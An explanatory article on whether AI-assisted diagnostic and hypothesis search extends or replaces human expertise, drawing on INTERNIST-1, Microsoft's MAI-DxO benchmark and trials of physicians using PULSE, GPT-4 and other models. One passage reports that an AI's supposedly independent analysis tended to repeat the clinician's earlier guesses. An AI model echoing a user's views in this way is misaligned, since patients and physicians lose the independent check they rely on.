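# Does AI-assisted search over large hypothesis spaces extend human expertise, or substitute for it?

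## Search, checking and expertise

AI-assisted search uses artificial intelligence to generate and rank candidate answers to a problem, usually far more than a person could go through. Physicians use it to suggest diagnoses, engineers to lay out circuits, programmers to find faults in code and mathematicians to find proofs. People with long training used to propose the answers themselves, and they are still usually responsible for the result. It is disputed whether the search extends their expertise, roughly as a telescope extends eyesight, or substitutes for it, so that the expert contributes little beyond approving the answer.

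Whether AI-assisted search extends expertise or substitutes for it depends largely on how easily people can check a proposed answer. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, but confirming a diagnosis may require a biopsy, and sometimes only an autopsy can confirm it.

### Generating, ranking and testing

A hypothesis space is the set of all candidate answers to a problem. For a patient with a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anemia, it is every disease or combination of diseases that could produce those findings. Randolph Miller, who co-developed the 1980s diagnostic program Quick Medical Reference (QMR), recounts in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (2010) that it returned 135 ranked possibilities for these findings, with an infection of the heart's inner lining first. Physicians call such a ranked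 list a differential diagnosis.

Engineering spaces get large because independent choices multiply. Suppose a truss bridge has 20 bars and the designer can pick any of ten thicknesses for each. That alone makes 10^20 possible bridges, and a computer evaluating a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years to get through. (Most of them would be terrible bridges, but somebody has to find a way of skipping those.)

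Search consists of generating candidates from the space and ranking them by how promising they are. Testing is a separate step that uses evidence beyond the ranking to find out whether a candidate is correct. A system can be very good at search and leave all the testing to someone else.

One of the first programs to search a scientific hypothesis space was DENDRAL, which a Stanford group began in the mid-1960s. It was designed to work out from a molecule's mass spectrum how its atoms are joined. The spectrum records the fragments the molecule breaks into under a beam of electrons. In *DENDRAL*, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) call the method plan-generate-test. A planning program used the spectrum to require some groupings of atoms and forbid others. A generator then listed, without repeats, every arrangement that met those constraints. Finally, a testing program predicted the spectrum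 of each arrangement for comparison with the measured one.

The group proved that the generator's algorithm was complete, so a structure could be missing from the list only if a stated constraint had excluded it. In a demonstration of the interactive version, the user entered the formula C12H14O and nine further constraints, such as the absence of methyl groups, and got back 47 structures. A chemist could then add constraints to shorten the list, or examine the remaining structures using judgment that nobody had managed to write into the program. Lindsay and colleagues mention that the generator might also suit circuit design, though they knew of no one who had tried it.

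INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, did something similar for internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. The program retrieved every disease that could cause any of the patient's findings and scored each one. A disease gained between 1 and 80 points for each finding it could explain, with 80 for a finding that occurs in no other disease. It lost up to 30 points for each finding that is common in patients with the disease but was absent in this patient, and up to 40 for each of the patient's findings it left unexplained.

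The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors, the other diseases that explained much the same findings, and declared a diagnosis once the leader was ahead by 90 points. If the lead was smaller, it printed questions for the physician, chosen to confirm the leading disease or rule out its competitors, and then scored everything again. The scores only ranked the diseases, so when the Pittsburgh group tried the program on published cases, they checked its diagnoses mostly against the pathologist's report.

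### Augmentation, synergy and substitution

Augmentation means the expert with AI does better than the expert alone. Synergy is stricter, because the pair must also do better than the AI alone. Substitution means the AI alone does at least as well as the pair, so the expert adds nothing to the result.

Suppose an expert diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly, an AI 85, and the expert with the AI's advice 80. The ten-case gain for the expert is augmentation. There is no synergy, because the AI alone would have diagnosed five more cases correctly. The same result is also substitution. From these figures, a hospital could report that its physicians improved by ten percentage points, and a critic could reply that involving the physicians lowered accuracy by five.

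Real experiments produce this pattern too. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) highlights an earlier study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds in photographs. Both tasks used the same participant pool, the same interface and an equally accurate AI. The table shows the study's scores next to invented ones.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Outcome |
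| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented diagnoses | 70% | 85% | 80% | augmentation and substitution |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | augmentation and substitution |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | augmentation and synergy |
| Invented diagnoses, weak AI | 80% | 60% | 70% | none of the three |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it. This hypothesis would explain why the bird and hotel results differed so much, though the participants were online crowdworkers rather than ornithologists. It is also consistent with their pooled result, in which human-AI pairs did better on average than the person alone but worse than whichever partner was better alone.

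Synergy is possible only if the expert and the AI make errors on different cases, so that each could correct the other. The 1982 trial of INTERNIST-1 found some errors of this kind. Miller and colleagues ran the program on 19 difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital, which had 43 confirmed major diagnoses between them. The program got 25 of these right, the hospital's clinicians 28, and the specialists who had discussed the cases at published conferences 35. The comparison somewhat favors the program because the team excluded 23 of the 42 cases it reviewed, all of which had a major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge base. The program missed 18 diagnoses, 7 of which both the clinicians and the specialists got right. In 7 other instances, the program was right where the clinicians or the specialist had failed.

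INTERNIST-1 and the physicians could each have corrected some of the other's errors, but nobody measured how physicians performed when working *with* the program. The paper's description of such programs as tools for "extending the capabilities of the physician" was an untested aim. Medical informatics later adopted augmentation as something close to a founding principle. In 2009 Charles Friedman proposed a "fundamental theorem" of the field, that a person working with an information resource is better than the same person without it. In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) propose a stronger claim of synergy, that a health system that keeps improving how people and AI work together "will outperform humans or AI alone." They offer arguments but no data, and the hotel reviews show that the claim can easily be false for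 a particular pairing of person and AI.

Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, because using the AI alone is not an option there, however well it scores.

### Checking, understanding and trusting

Checking a result means establishing whether it is correct, by test, measurement, proof or expert review. Understanding it means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. Trusting it means relying on it without checking it oneself, which is reasonable given good grounds, such as a long record of right answers or a check by someone competent. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's answer with less scrutiny than it needs.

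Checking, understanding and trusting a result are different things, and one can easily occur without another. Anyone who can multiply can check that two given numbers are the factors of a third without knowing how somebody found them. A physician may understand how a disease would produce a patient's symptoms even though the patient has a different disease. Most people trust a thermometer they have neither checked nor understood.

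INTERNIST-1's most frequent fault in the 1982 trial, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, it attributed the patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy (a brain disorder that follows liver failure). Low potassium helps cause that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. A physician would have needed to understand how the disease works to catch this error, because checking only the name of the disease would not have revealed it.

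A process is epistemically opaque to a person who cannot inspect all the steps that bear on whether its output is justified. In a review of *Extending Ourselves*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's 2004 book on computational science, Thagard writes that this can happen because the computation runs too fast to follow or because no explicit algorithm links input to output. INTERNIST-1 was hardly opaque in the second sense, since a patient reader could have added up its points by hand. Its explanations were still poor, so being able to inspect every step does not guarantee understanding.

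### Why breadth makes checking harder

Suppose a hypothesis space holds 1,000,000 candidates, of which 100 are true. A test has 90% sensitivity (it passes 90% of the true candidates) and 99% specificity (it rejects 99% of the false ones). Testing every candidate gives 90 true hits. It also gives 9,999 false hits, because 1% of the 999,900 false candidates pass, so under 1% of the hits are true.

If an expert first picks out 100 candidates, 10 of them true, the same test passes 9 of those 10 and, on average, 0.9 of the 90 false ones, so about 91% of the hits are true.

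Passing the test multiplies the odds that a candidate is true by 90, whether the candidate comes from the full space or the shortlist, because 90% of true candidates pass and only 1% of false ones do. The odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:111 in the full space, and from 1:9 to 10:1 on the shortlist.

The shortlist yields only 9 true candidates, though, while the wide search yields 90, and the other 81 may include an answer that no expert would have thought of. Whether the wide search is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to retest its hits. If all 10,089 hits go through a second test of the same quality, about 45% of those that pass will be true. After a third test, about 99% will be. Retesting may be easy on a computer, but ten thousand biopsies are not feasible. These figures also assume that the tests err independently. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, as it might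 when the same AI is asked twice, the same false candidates will keep passing.

A good AI ranking can replace the expert's shortlist. If an AI generates a million candidates and places 10 true ones among its top 100, that top 100 is as good as the expert's shortlist. Generating more candidates does harm when the ranking is poor or when people read too far down the list. The arithmetic alone is therefore no reason to prefer a human shortlist, but it does show that someone or something has to make one unless the test is extremely good.

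Hospital software that warns physicians about risky prescriptions has this problem. Lovis, in *Health, Digital Health and Decision Support* (2022), points out that each rule in such a system may have a low rate of false alarms, but when thousands of rules are applied to a complicated case, some false alarms are nearly certain. Lovis cites a comparison of two commercial products in which 3.55% of one product's alerts for hospital inpatients were correct, compared with 83.81% for the other, which issued 94% fewer alerts. The second product's rules were also more accurate, so breadth explains only part of the difference.

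The wide search can match the shortlist's 91% only if the test passes no more than about 9 in a million false candidates. Few medical tests come close to that, but proof checkers do. A proof checker, such as Lean, is software that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Barring a bug, it rejects a faulty proof however many attempts came before it. Widening the search then requires very little beyond more computing time. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, and knowing that a proof passed does not mean they understand it.

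### The "Greek oracle"

INTERNIST-1 began as an attempt to capture the reasoning of one physician, Jack Myers. Myers was a former chairman of medicine at Pittsburgh with a photographic memory, and other clinicians brought him their hardest cases. The computer scientist Harry Pople analyzed how Myers thought aloud through such cases. Their first program searched networks of causes for a single explanation of everything wrong with the patient, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. After a year, they replaced it with the scoring scheme.

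According to Miller, a consultation with the finished program took a physician 60 to 90 minutes, spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary, typing it in and watching the program slowly work through it. This arrangement, in which the program diagnoses and the physician looks on, became known as the "Greek oracle" model. After a decade of building such a system, Miller and Masarie rejected the model in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), arguing that its ambition had helped to keep diagnostic programs from wide acceptance.

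Their replacement was QMR, which used the same knowledge base and answered within seconds or a few minutes. A physician could type in a suspected diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and what to look for next. The physician now generated the hypothesis, and the program helped to test it. The programs' own lists of diagnoses did not get much better. Lovis reports a trial that tested QMR and three rival systems on 105 diagnoses set by ten clinical experts. The systems got 52% to 71% of them right, and on average only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses they listed were relevant.

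Miller's reasons for dropping the oracle do not all apply equally well today. The lost hour was due in large part to the vocabulary and machines of the time. Miller also argued that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, so a program that takes over the whole task wastes the skill they still have. The 1982 scores supported this, with 25 diagnoses for the program and 35 for the discussants, but the argument would need new evidence if a program outscored its physicians. Miller's remaining reason, which does not depend on the scores, is that diagnosis is rarely a single step of matching findings to a disease. Someone has to take the patient's history, decide which test to order next, and sometimes try a treatment to see whether it works. INTERNIST-1 could ask for more findings, but in the trial it started from case reports in which physicians had already done most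 of this work.

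## An AI that diagnoses alone: Microsoft's MAI-DxO

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) does much of what INTERNIST-1 left to physicians. It starts from two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to stop. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced the first results in June 2025, and *Science* published a second round on October 22, 2026. Both times, the system working alone diagnosed far more cases than physicians working alone, and no other result in medicine is stronger evidence for substitution.

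### The benchmark

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built their test from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from one hospital's teaching conferences, where an expert reasons through a patient's puzzling illness before hearing the answer. The 1982 trial of INTERNIST-1 used older cases from the same hospital's conferences.

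Most tests of medical AI present the whole case at once, often with a multiple-choice question at the end. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, points out in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that AI now gets perfect scores on these tests, but "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) therefore withholds nearly everything at first. In one case, the opening information is that a 29-year-old woman is in the hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped. The physician or AI being evaluated can then ask questions, order tests, or end the case by committing to a diagnosis.

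A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases a finding only in response to a specific request. It will answer a question about the patient's recent travel but not a request for "blood work", because a real laboratory would need to know which test to run. It also does not interpret results.

Test-takers often ordered tests that the published case never mentioned. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which revealed that the test-taker was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues changed the gatekeeper so that it made up a result consistent with the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

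Each test has a price, taken mostly from a US health system's 2023 price list, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit. Without prices, an AI could order every test. Another model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5. A diagnosis counts as correct if it scores at least 4, and a 4 means that the core disease is right and treatment would stay largely the same.

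OpenAI's o3 judged the diagnoses in the 2025 round and was also the model inside the best version of MAI-DxO. That looks like a conflict of interest, but Microsoft's physicians also regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with o3 on five of the 112, and thought it had graded four of those too strictly.

### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO consists of a single language model with instructions to play five doctors. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the diagnoses on the list. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. "Dr. Stewardship" suggests cheaper tests that would be equally informative and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal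 little. "Dr. Checklist" makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives a diagnosis. (Since all five doctors are the same model, they presumably share its blind spots.)

Nori and colleagues describe how MAI-DxO worked through a case from June 2025. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with shortness of breath, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and major blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause such thickening. Erdheim-Chester disease, in which certain immune cells build up in the body's tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. The panel chose a cheap blood test for IgG4, which came back normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease moved to first and IgG4-related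 disease fell to third. The panel then ordered a biopsy, leg X-rays and a gene test, and specified in advance which cells in the biopsy would prove Erdheim-Chester disease. The biopsy report described those cells, and the X-rays showed the bone changes typical of the disease.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, retells the *Science* paper's example, a case of scurvy. The patient had been falling repeatedly for months, had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and was losing teeth. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's GPT-5 concentrated on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several factors but missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with very little fruit. It considered scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

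Few physicians today would think of scurvy in a patient who keeps falling over, but any physician could order a vitamin C test and read the result. In a case like this, the AI does the search and the physician can still check the answer. A diagnosis of Erdheim-Chester disease is much harder to check, because someone has to take a needle biopsy of the tissue around a kidney and a pathologist has to interpret it.

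### Two rounds of results

For their 2025 study, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The physicians questioned the same gatekeeper through a chat window and could not use search engines, language models or other outside resources. Together they gave 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases, spending about 12 minutes per case, and got 19.9% right. The best physician got 41% right.

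The AI systems ran on all 304 cases, but this does not explain their lead, because they did slightly better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set. The models could not have memorized the answers to most of those 56, because journals published them after the models' training data ended.

The ban on reference materials was harder to defend, because real physicians look things up. Nori and colleagues had imposed it because the original cases are online. The *Science* paper, which *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) cites under the same title as the 2025 version, addressed this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, compared with 22% for those without. The newer round also used GPT-5 instead of o3 and added a second set of cases. The table combines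 Nori and colleagues' 2025 figures with the 2026 figures that EconoTimes and 凤凰网 report for the journal cases.

| Round | Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Generalists without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO, one panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO, one panel on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
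| 2025 | MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Generalists without references | 22% | – |
| 2026 | Generalists with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The headline score fell from 85.5% in 2025 to 83% in 2026, but the system probably did not get worse. The 85.5% came from running several panels separately and having another panel choose among their answers. Judging by cost, the 83% looks more like the result of a single panel, and a single panel scored 81.9% in 2025.

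Most of the lead over physicians comes from the language model itself. Without an orchestrator, o3 and GPT-5 each solved nearly 79% of the cases. The panel added 3.3 percentage points in 2025, which was not statistically significant, and 4.3 in 2026, or about 13 of the 304 cases. Cases like the scurvy patient's therefore do occur, but not very often.

The orchestrator matters more for cost. It reduced GPT-5's spending by about a third, though physicians who could use references still spent less. Only the version with a budget was both cheaper and more accurate than those physicians. The costs are list prices for simulated tests, so a hospital should not expect to save the same amounts.

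### From beating physicians to replacing them

The physicians were generalists working alone, as WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also notes, and would normally have referred many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues concede this, and ask whether the AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital's team. Specialists did better than the hospital's own clinicians in the 1982 trial, so a team of specialists would probably have scored above 36%, though nobody knows by how much. But many patients never reach a specialist, and someone has to work out which specialist they need. For a clinic with one generalist and no specialists to refer patients to, comparing the AI with a single physician is about right.

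The patients were simulated, which probably raised everyone's scores. The gatekeeper, a model with access to the final diagnosis, gives precise answers in clinical language. In the Erdheim-Chester run, it made up both the biopsy report and the X-ray findings, and these clearly confirmed the diagnosis, whereas real biopsies are sometimes inconclusive. The physicians had the same gatekeeper, so this hardly affects the comparison with them, but it is a reason to doubt that MAI-DxO would solve 83% of such cases in a hospital.

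Every case in the journal set also had a diagnosis worth publishing. None of the patients was healthy or had something that would clear up by itself, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have. Suppose one in 1,000 patients with vague symptoms has a rare disease, and the AI diagnoses it in 83% of the patients who have it and 2% of those who do not. Among 100,000 such patients, it would correctly diagnose 83 and wrongly diagnose about 2,000. The 2% is invented, because the benchmark cannot be used to measure the real rate.

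The second set of cases helps a little because its 325 emergency patients, taken from hospital records, had more typical illnesses. MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80% of them correctly and physicians 47%, so the gap narrowed from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still large. But these patients also had a diagnosis to find, so the set does not show how the system would handle people with nothing seriously wrong.

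Even if none of these objections held, the results would not show that the AI substitutes for physicians' expertise, because that depends on how physicians do *with* the AI. The 2025 physicians could not use language models. The reports on the 2026 round give scores for physicians with and without references, but mention no group that worked with MAI-DxO. Both rounds therefore compare the AI alone with physicians working without it. Trials of AI-assisted physicians and of pooled diagnoses offer better evidence of how the two would do together.

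The scores suggest that a physician would have little room to improve on the AI. If a physician were equally likely to solve a case whether or not MAI-DxO solved it, then out of 100 journal cases, the AI would be right and a physician with references wrong on about 53, and the physician would be right and the AI wrong on about 6. A physician who could recognize those 6 would raise the pair's score from 83% to 89%, but one who couldn't would do better to accept the AI's answer every time. The actual number of cases that only the physician solves is probably below 6, since the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for the physician too.

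According to EconoTimes, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will talk to MAI-DxO in Microsoft's next study, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. Using real patients is an important improvement, but the study, as described, still won't test physicians working with the AI.

### Whether physicians can judge the output

To supervise a system like this, physicians have to be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley et al., 2025) provides indirect evidence on whether they can. In this study, physicians read differential diagnoses without being told whether they were written by a human expert or by CaBot, an AI that writes the expert's part in the same kind of teaching conference. They identified the author correctly in only 26% of trials,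 whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. They also rated CaBot's texts higher for quality.

A physician who is bad at telling whether a person or a machine wrote an argument might still be good at spotting mistakes in it. But the CaBot result shows that physicians cannot rely on machine-written reasoning to sound wrong, or even to sound like a machine. If a polished argument makes them more inclined to agree, they may be at greater risk of automation bias with CaBot than they were with INTERNIST-1, whose explanations were poor enough to put people off.

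*Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1, an older model than o3, on real emergency patients. At triage, when little information was available, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close to it for about two thirds of the patients. Two attending physicians working from the same records each did so for roughly half. Other physicians graded the answers without being told where they came from, and usually could not tell. The graders knew the eventual diagnosis, though, so their grades show that experts can check such answers when they have information that a physician in an emergency room lacks. The summary in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends such models for second opinions, especially early in care, and only as adjuncts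 until prospective trials have been done.

HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a contrasting result on early diagnosis. In a *JAMA Network Open* study, Rao and colleagues found that language models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses beforehand. The two studies scored different tasks, so both findings could be right. If Rao and colleagues are right, a physician who takes an early list from a model and stops there is relying on it for the task it does worst. MAI-DxO can recover from a poor list because it keeps testing, as it did when the IgG4 result came back normal. A physician can do the same with a list from any source, if a test would separate the candidates and the patient can safely have it.

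## Physicians given an AI's suggestions: PULSE and NOHARM

MAI-DxO diagnosed alone, but a physician who uses an AI usually reads its suggestions and then decides. Five recent studies tested this arrangement, and in all five, physicians scored higher with an AI than without one. Four of the studies also scored the AI alone, and the assisted physicians usually did no better than the AI.

### How widely PULSE searches

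PULSE is a diagnostic system built around a language model that its developers trained further on medical texts. Given a patient's record, the model generates eight lists of possible diagnoses, at a setting that makes the lists differ. It merges the lists, treating synonyms as one disease, and keeps the ten candidates that appear most consistently. For each candidate, PULSE retrieves 20 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research. The model then summarizes what is relevant to the patient and ranks the diagnoses a final time. PULSE only generates and ranks diagnoses, so any testing is still up to the physician.

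Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested PULSE on 82 difficult endocrinology (hormone disorder) cases. They compared it with one senior specialist, eight junior specialists and eight residents (physicians still in training). For each case, a participant named a main diagnosis and three alternatives. Top-1 accuracy is how often the main diagnosis was right, and top-4 accuracy is how often any of the four was right. The table shows these scores without assistance and the average number of different diseases a participant named across all the cases.

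| Who diagnosed | Different diseases named | Top-1 | Top-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PULSE | 270 | 57.3% | 79.3% |
| Senior specialist | 209 | 65.9% | 82.9% |
| Junior specialists | 198 | 34.6% | 57.6% |
| Residents | 148 | 23.4% | 30.7% |

The senior specialist named 61 fewer diseases than PULSE but got more cases right. The specialist's main diagnosis was correct in 54 cases, compared with 47 for PULSE. Counting the alternative diagnoses too, the specialist got 68 right and PULSE got 65. Neither difference is statistically significant with so few cases, and one person can't represent senior specialists in general.

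Part of the variety in PULSE's diagnoses came from error. Huang and colleagues found that it tended to pick rarer or more elaborate diagnoses than the evidence supported. For example, it misdiagnosed familial hypercholesterolemia (inherited high cholesterol) as the rarer homozygous form, which is inherited from both parents. Such mistakes increase the number of different diseases PULSE names, but the diagnoses are wrong. PULSE also suggested cancer too readily, for instance in patients whose calcium was high only because they had been immobile.

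The residents' results support breadth more strongly. Their three alternative diagnoses raised their accuracy by only 7 percentage points, while PULSE's alternatives raised its accuracy by 22. When a resident's first choice was wrong, the right disease was usually missing from the list. Residents left out Liddle syndrome, an inherited form of high blood pressure, and thyroid lymphoma, both of which PULSE found. One junior specialist, however, ranked the right disease first in only 15% of cases but listed it in 63%. More suggestions would do little for this specialist, who mainly needed help with ranking.

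The physicians had the most difficulty with rare diseases. Junior specialists' accuracy fell to 25.6% for diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. There is only thin evidence that PULSE was stable by comparison. Huang and colleagues describe it that way because its decline was not statistically significant, but its odds of a right answer fell by about 22% with each of the two steps toward rarer diseases, compared with about 31% for the junior specialists. A real decline would also have been harder to detect in PULSE, because it answered each case only once, while the junior specialists' figure pools several people's answers to each case.

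### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

Five of the junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then reviewed them with PULSE's answers. They corrected 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes. They sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from PULSE, but all five still improved overall, finishing with 47.6% to 56.1% of their main diagnoses correct.

Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answers along with the case. The specialists got 45.1% to 59.8% right, and the residents got 48.8% to 62.2%. The best assisted resident outscored every assisted specialist, although residents without PULSE averaged 23.4%.

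Both arrangements produced augmentation. The five specialists who diagnosed first all scored below PULSE's own 57.3%, so their results also count as substitution. In the other group, the best resident beat PULSE by four cases and the best specialist by two. Those two results meet the definition of synergy, but with six people in the group, they could easily be luck. Nobody using PULSE reached the 65.9% that the senior specialist scored unassisted. The senior specialist never worked with PULSE, so the study did not test it with the physician most likely to catch its errors.

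A physician assisted by an AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if they correct more errors than they introduce. PULSE got 35 of its 82 main diagnoses wrong. Huang and colleagues' percentages imply that each specialist who diagnosed first and then saw PULSE's suggestions was right on at most 3 of those 35 cases, and wrong on 4 to 10 of the 47 that PULSE got right. The physicians who had PULSE from the start departed from its diagnoses more often. They were right on 3 to 14 of the cases it got wrong, and wrong on 6 to 20 of the cases it got right.

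In 18 of the 35 cases, the right disease was already second, third or fourth on PULSE's list, so the physician only had to choose it over PULSE's first suggestion. On the whole, though, physicians made the lists worse. PULSE's four suggestions included the right disease in 79% of cases, compared with 67% to 76% for the five specialists' final lists and 72% to 76% for the assisted residents'.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged whether each diagnosis matched the reference, and it might grade another language model's wording more leniently than a physician's. The study's before-and-after design is a bigger problem. The five specialists had already considered every case once, and nobody reconsidered the cases without PULSE, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

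It is hard to tell whether the order mattered with PULSE, because different people used it in the two arrangements. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) assigned the order at random. Its 70 clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who saw it second scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the orders could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better. The AI alone scored 87%, though its lead over both groups could also be chance.

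The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. The AI apparently tended to adopt diagnoses the clinician had already typed in. An AI that repeats a physician's guess is unlikely to correct it, so its opinion is probably more useful if it hasn't seen the physician's.

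More experienced physicians may be better at combining their judgment with an AI's. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, had nine physicians diagnose 110 patients with rare diseases, then diagnose them again two weeks later with the reasoning of the AI RareSeek-R1. The three senior physicians improved from 57.6% to 67.0%, while the AI alone scored 58.2%. The table compares these results with those of the other two studies, using group averages for PULSE's unassisted scores.

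| AI and order | Physicians | Alone | With AI | AI alone | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PULSE, seen second | Junior specialists | 34.6% | 47.6–56.1% | 57.3% | augmentation and substitution |
| PULSE, seen from the start | Junior specialists | 34.6% | 45.1–59.8% | 57.3% | augmentation, synergy for the best |
| PULSE, seen from the start | Residents | 23.4% | 48.8–62.2% | 57.3% | augmentation, synergy for the best |
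| GPT-4, seen second | Mixed | 75% | 82% | 87% | augmentation and substitution |
| GPT-4, seen first | Mixed | 75% | 85% | 87% | augmentation and substitution |
| RareSeek-R1, seen second | Junior | 37.6% | 54.5% | 58.2% | augmentation and substitution |
| RareSeek-R1, seen second | Mid-level | 47.9% | 59.7% | 58.2% | augmentation and synergy |
| RareSeek-R1, seen second | Senior | 57.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | augmentation and synergy |

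The RareSeek-R1 results fit Vaccaro and colleagues' suspicion that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, but they are weak evidence for it. There were only three physicians at each level, and they too were reading the cases for a second time. The 110 patients had only 12 diseases between them, so an attentive physician might have noticed that the same few kept coming up.

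### Management plans in NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) evaluates advice on which tests to order, which drugs to start or stop, and whom to refer the patient to. Its 100 cases come from real messages in which Stanford primary care physicians asked specialists for advice. A later version adds a randomized trial from April 2026.

The trial had 101 physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions, for a total of 606 plans. In one condition, they could use internet searches and medical references but no AI. In another, they could chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the third, they could use anything they liked, including commercial AI products made for physicians. Because everyone worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out.

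For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or higher belong in a good plan, and actions rated 3 or lower should be avoided. Each action has a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether an error involving it would be mild, moderate or severe. Precision is the weighted share of a plan's actions that the raters considered appropriate. Recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

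In an invented case, four actions are appropriate, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. A physician recommends the first and the last, plus an inappropriate action with a weight of 8. Precision is 25/33, recall is 25/34, and the score is about 75%. If the physician then adds the missing action with a weight of 8 at an AI's suggestion, the score rises to 88%. But if the physician also accepts an inappropriate suggestion with a weight of 24, the score drops to 67%, lower than before the AI's suggestions.

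Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not, though Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. Some physicians with access to AI never used it. The gap between plans written with AI and plans written without it is larger than the gap between conditions, but physicians chose whether to use the AI, so their skill or the difficulty of the case may explain some of the larger gap.

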